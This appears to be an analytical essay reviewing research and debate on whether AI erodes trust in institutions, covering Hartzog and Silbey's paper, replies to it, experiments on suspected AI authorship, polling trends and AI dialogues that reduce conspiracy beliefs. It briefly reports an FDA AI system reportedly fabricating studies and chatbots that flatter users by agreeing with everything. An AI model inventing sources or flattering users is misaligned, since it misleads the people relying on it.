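They first argue that AI erodes expertise. Because its answers look accurate, staff hand over tasks that require skill, and managers under financial pressure replace people whose work a machine can do well enough. The remaining staff get less practice, and experienced employees no longer pass on what they know to their successors. Wrong answers also do damage because someone has to find and correct them. For example, Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, reportedly made up studies.

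AI also cuts short institutions' decision-making. Suppose an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay. A patient may learn that her costs have risen but not whether there was a good reason. The AI's developers have made a moral choice that the insurer's staff used to make, and neither the staff nor the patient can see the rule well enough to argue with it. Or suppose the tax authority tells a man that he owes $100,000 because its AI found the debt, but nobody can explain how. Hartzog and Silbey consider such a demand illegitimate even if the sum is correct, because the rule of law requires reasons that people can examine and contest.

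The last step is isolation, since time with a chatbot takes away from time with colleagues or neighbors. A chatbot that agrees with everything also gives its user no practice in handling disagreement. The paper draws on the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea of generalized reciprocity, which means doing someone a favor and trusting that somebody else will return it one day. People who rarely deal with one another have little reason for that trust. An institution whose members can't argue and cooperate then adapts badly, loses its legitimacy and eventually fails.

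Parts of the paper are out of date, including its claim that AI systems rarely generate original ideas. A more basic problem is that Hartzog and Silbey call these effects "inevitable" once people use AI everywhere. They discuss Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson's proposal to let a bureaucracy use AI if particular humans stay accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and the system doesn't make the bureaucracy less legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey answer that people in a hurry, or with money to make, will weaken these safeguards. They may well be right, but then the incentives around AI are to blame as much as its design, and a court with enough money and patient managers might escape much of the damage.

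### Perlman's question and other replies

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response in January 2026. According to his abstract, which the blog post *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, the original paper never makes clear what it compares AI-using institutions with. Perlman thinks it compares them with ideal institutions, such as universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that hold everyone to account. He argues that real institutions often fall short of these ideals and that AI might repair some of their faults.

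His best example is people who can't afford a lawyer. An AI system's imperfect legal help compares badly with a competent lawyer's, but many of its users would otherwise have no help. A tenant who understands an eviction notice because a chatbot explained it may attend the hearing and leave with a better opinion of the court.

Perlman's objection weakens the prediction that AI will destroy institutions more than it weakens the worry behind it. An institution that already works badly can still get worse, and some harms may take years to appear. If a law firm stops giving junior lawyers routine work, its clients may notice nothing until the senior lawyers retire. A comparison this year between firms with and without AI would not show that loss.

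The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026. He read Perlman as arguing for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the original paper as calling for precaution because the danger was so severe and irreversible. Horwitz called AI "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". He pointed to The New York Times in 2020, when reporters attacked the paper's opinion editor, James Bennet, and the publisher gave in. To Horwitz, this showed that people had stopped respecting institutional roles before chatbots arrived. Others might see it as staff holding an editor to account, but AI didn't cause the dispute on either reading.

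Perlman had disclosed that the AI model Claude was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text", though he had thought of nearly all the points himself. Horwitz responded by putting Perlman's name in quotation marks, but granted that "Perlman" had raised the question skillfully. Horwitz seems to have doubted the author a little without thinking less of the argument.

The AI critic Gary Marcus praised the paper highly, but said in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that its title should say "generative AI", because its argument applied to current approaches, not every possible one. The conversation *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) covered the gap between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies. It also covered the case for building AI tools to suit particular institutions, which would make little sense if AI doomed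 any institution that used it.

### What would remain if AI sounded cold

If no AI system simulated sincerity or care, staff would still hand over difficult work and lose their skills, and the insurer's filter would still refuse to pay bills for reasons nobody could see. Those two steps therefore don't depend on simulated care, and someone could accept both while rejecting everything in premise 3 about sincerity.

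Isolation depends much more on simulated care. Hartzog and Silbey worry about people who turn to a machine "for warmth, connection, and emotional soothing", which few people would seek from a system that issues parking tickets. But a machine that shows no warmth can also displace human contact. Someone who orders medicine through an AI agent no longer talks to the pharmacist, even if the agent is curt.

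Simulated care could also make the other two harms harder to notice. A patient who gets a blunt refusal from her insurer may demand an explanation, while one who gets a sympathetic refusal may feel that somebody considered her case and did their best. If so, warm language would discourage challenges that might have corrected bad decisions. This extension of the argument is plausible, but the experiments on warmth didn't test whether people contest kindly worded refusals less often.

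One of the paper's three steps is relevant to the argument about simulated care, and the other two could reduce trust for separate reasons. If a poll found less trust in hospitals that use AI, lost expertise might explain the result just as well as insincere letters.

### Suspicion of every message

Under premise 4, people who know that AI can write kind words may begin to doubt all kind words. Researchers call a related pattern the replicant effect. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) defines it as a fall in trust between people when someone suspects AI was involved, and reports it in settings including chats, online dating and email.

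In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that readers trusted Airbnb hosts less if their profiles were labeled as written with an AI writing assistant, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026). People had written all of the profiles.

One detail of that study complicates the prediction. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that readers trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only when these were mixed with supposedly human-written ones. Readers trusted the profiles about equally when all were labeled as AI and when all were labeled as human. The AI label may therefore have counted against a host mainly because other hosts seemed to have made more effort. If all hospitals used AI for their letters, this kind of suspicion might fade, though perhaps only because patients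 no longer expected a letter to reveal anything about its sender.

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, compared suspected use of AI with actual use. They had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. The app offered some participants "smart replies", short suggested answers they could send with one tap, which made up 14.3% of all messages. Participants couldn't see which of the messages they received were smart replies. Afterward they guessed how often their partner had used smart replies, and rated the partner.

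The more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and friendly they found that partner, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. But actual use made people see their partner as more cooperative and feel closer to them, probably in part because the replies tended to be positive in tone. Suspicion was only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22), so actual use explained about 5% of the variation in suspicion.

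The evidence is stronger for the effect of using smart replies than for the effect of suspecting their use. The researchers assigned access to smart replies at random, which let them estimate the effect of using them, but they didn't assign suspicion. Some people may have found their partner cold first and then guessed that a machine was responsible, so Hohenstein and colleagues describe the link between suspicion and low ratings as a correlation. Smart replies are also much cruder than a letter from a current chatbot.

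When people mostly guess at who used AI, they end up suspecting innocent people. Suppose AI helped write 40 of 100 letters, and readers suspect half of each group. They will distrust 20 letters that involved AI and 30 that did not, so 60% of the suspected letters will come from people who wrote every word themselves. Bok described this harm in medicine, where a patient stops believing an honest doctor because other doctors lied.

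In November 2026 Joos and colleagues reported an experiment with 214 regular LinkedIn users that bears on whether readers become suspicious in the first place. Two AI models revised six real posts from before 2020, following instructions that ranged from "Refine this post" to a request to add a new idea. Each participant rated one original and three revised posts, all unlabeled, and only later judged whether a human alone had written each one.

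AI revision had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent the posts seemed. Participants identified the revised posts with 49% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and when unsure they tended to assume that a person had written the post. More detailed instructions produced posts that readers trusted more but also recognized more easily as AI's work. The instructions that raised ratings most asked the model to add an idea, so readers rated posts as more trustworthy when they contained something the author had not thought of.

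These readers fit the first outcome in premise 4, trusting what may not deserve it, better than the second. But people wrote the first draft of every post, and a post about a product launch expresses little concern for anyone. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, reports that people object less to AI itself than to the belief that someone has outsourced personal effort, especially when a message matters emotionally. A letter about a death would be a stronger test of that reaction than a LinkedIn post.

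Suspicion might grow if AI began to act in people's names. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about AI "clones" that would post and reply for them. Participants expected clones to be convenient but also to make online communities more skeptical. They were mostly reacting to imagined products, so their answers are a reason to investigate the risk but don't measure it.

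All of this research concerns people's trust in a message or in whoever sent it. To affect institutions in general, suspicion of a nurse's letter, for example, would have to spread to the nurse, then to the hospital, and then to medicine as a whole. The experiments provide little evidence about the last two steps.

### When good writing stops being evidence

A sign can lose its value even if nobody becomes suspicious of anyone, as the earlier calculation about 200 nurses showed. The job market provides evidence of this. A carefully tailored cover letter used to take time, so an employer could treat it as a sign of a capable and interested applicant. AI can now tailor one in seconds.

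Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert examined the consequences in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for individual jobs. They measured how closely each application matched the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterward.

The two economists then built a model of the market and used it to simulate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These percentages describe where the market might end up rather than an observed change.

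This is the clearest evidence that easily produced AI writing can make a useful sign uninformative. It also shows that able workers are harmed, because they write as well as before but employers can no longer pick them out.

However, the applications were evidence of ability and effort, not of goodwill, and the study doesn't show that employers came to distrust freelancers or the website. An employer who stops paying attention to cover letters can look at past reviews or set a short test, while a hospital patient has fewer other kinds of evidence to use. The damage to institutions depends on how good the remaining evidence is, and on whether people can get it before they need to rely on someone.

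### Turning to chatbots instead

Trust in institutions might also fall because people take their questions to chatbots and deal less with doctors, teachers and officials. Giddens argues that these encounters are how people come to trust systems they can't judge for themselves, so losing them could weaken trust even if every chatbot gave good answers.

Hartzog and Silbey cite a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, in which half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. In the same report, 47% of teachers and 50% of parents were concerned that AI was weakening connections among students. The students' answer is more useful than the adults' worries because the students were describing their own experience. But a student can feel less connected to a teacher without distrusting the school, and a student who already felt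 distant from her teachers might turn to AI for that reason.

Surveys such as those of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public views of AI, compare trust in chatbots with trust in officials and professionals. A higher score for chatbots would not by itself show that people had moved their trust from either group to chatbots. A voter who gives her chatbot four out of five and her representative two may have rated the representative that low for 20 years. She may also mean different things by the two scores, if she trusts the chatbot to explain a tax form but doesn't trust the representative to keep his promises. To find out whether chatbots are replacing officials as a source people trust, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether their trust in officials fell as they used chatbots more.

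Using a chatbot is even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues describe what Sarah Kreps and others call a "trust paradox", in which people are far more willing to use AI technologies than their trust in them would suggest. Someone may ask a chatbot about a rash at midnight because the clinic is closed. As Perlman's argument implies, the effect also depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have called a nurse, the hospital has lost a chance to earn her trust. It has lost little if she would have done nothing, and it may gain a patient if the chatbot tells her to go in.

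### Decades of falling trust

If chatbots were a major cause of distrust in institutions, one might expect long-running polls to show a sharp drop after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Two American polling series allow a rough check. Gallup averages the share of people who have "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in various institutions, and the Pew Research Center tracks the share who trust the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time.

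| | Early figure | 2022, before ChatGPT | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: average confidence in institutions | 48% (1979) | 27% | 28% |
| Pew: trust in the federal government | 73% (1958) | 20% | 17% |

Gallup's average fell by 21 points before ChatGPT and rose by one afterward. In Pew's series, 53 of the 56 points of decline came before ChatGPT. Trust in government rose for a while after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so the decline was not steady, but chatbots can't have caused most of it.

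The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted the federal government. This is ten points higher than in Pew's 2025 poll, but the two organizations ask different questions, so trust may not have risen by that much.

Low trust is also found outside the United States. When the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed people in 30 countries in 2023, 39% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 44% had low trust or none. Among people who felt they had a say in government, 69% trusted it, compared with 22% of those who felt they did not. This is only a correlation, but it is a better fit for the concern about decisions that nobody can contest than for the concern about insincere letters.

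The flat trend in Gallup's figures doesn't rule out an effect of AI either. AI might have reduced trust by four points while recovery from the pandemic raised it by five. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because inflation, wars and elections affected the same people in the same years. Party politics alone can cause large movements. In Pew's polls, trust in the federal government fell from 35% in 2024 to 9% in 2025 among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans, after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

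A national trend has no comparison group, since nearly everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time. Hospitals allow a comparison because they adopt drafting tools on different dates. Researchers could compare patients' trust at hospitals that use the tools with trust at similar hospitals that have not yet started. They could also ask patients at the hospitals without the tools how much they trust medicine in general, to see whether distrust had spread from the other hospitals.

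Even if trust were proven to have fallen, AI would not necessarily have done damage. As O'Neill warned, increasing trust is the wrong aim, and some institutions may deserve less trust than they have.

### AI that gives people reasons to trust

Some distrust of institutions rests on false beliefs, and conversations with AI can weaken these. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each person then had a three-round conversation with an AI model instructed to argue against the theory and tailor its arguments to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

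Many conspiracy theories accuse governments or scientists of hiding the truth, so someone who gives one up loses a bad reason to distrust them. But the experiment measured belief in conspiracies, and someone who no longer thinks the government staged the moon landings may still distrust it over taxes. The method would also work for false claims if someone gave the model different instructions. It brings people's trust closer to what institutions deserve only when the model's facts are right.

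AI might also help institutions deserve more trust. Hartzog and Silbey accept that slow and expensive institutions frustrate people and weaken trust, and AI would remove one of those causes if it let a benefits office answer in a day instead of a month. The earlier experiments by Kreps and Jakesch, in which AI-written replies from legislators increased constituents' trust, suggest that people can notice such an improvement. But the participants were rating replies in an experiment. Faster answers from a real office will help only if they are correct and someone there can fix any that aren't.

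Trust in institutions may also affect trust in AI. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. Participants rated ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek on two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is a judgment that the system is competent and reliable. Affective trust, which is closer to trust in Baier's sense, includes willingness to share one's feelings with the system and confidence that it will understand and help. Participants also rated their trust in the government's handling of AI.

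The table shows estimated trust, on five-point scales, for people whose trust in the government is one standard deviation below or above the average.

| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Cognitive trust, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Affective trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Affective trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 |

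People who trusted the government more also trusted both chatbots more, and the difference was larger for DeepSeek, the Chinese one. DeepSeek's lead in affective trust was 0.09 points among people with low trust in the government and 0.43 among those with high trust. Huang and colleagues argue that people judge an AI system by their view of the government when they can't inspect the system themselves. On their interpretation, users who trust the government may even see a Chinese model's restrictions as protection rather than a fault.

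The survey can't establish that trust passes from institutions to AI, because it measured everything at one time. Someone who enjoys using DeepSeek might come to think better of the government's AI policy, or some people may be more trusting than others. Most of the sample were students, and a scale about AI policy is weak evidence about trust in courts or hospitals. But if trust passes from institutions to AI even in part, a poll in which the same people distrust both is poor evidence that AI caused their distrust of institutions.

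A patient who already trusts her hospital may extend that trust to its AI-written letters without checking whether they deserve it. A patient whom the hospital has treated badly may dismiss the same letters, including a correct warning to come in at once.
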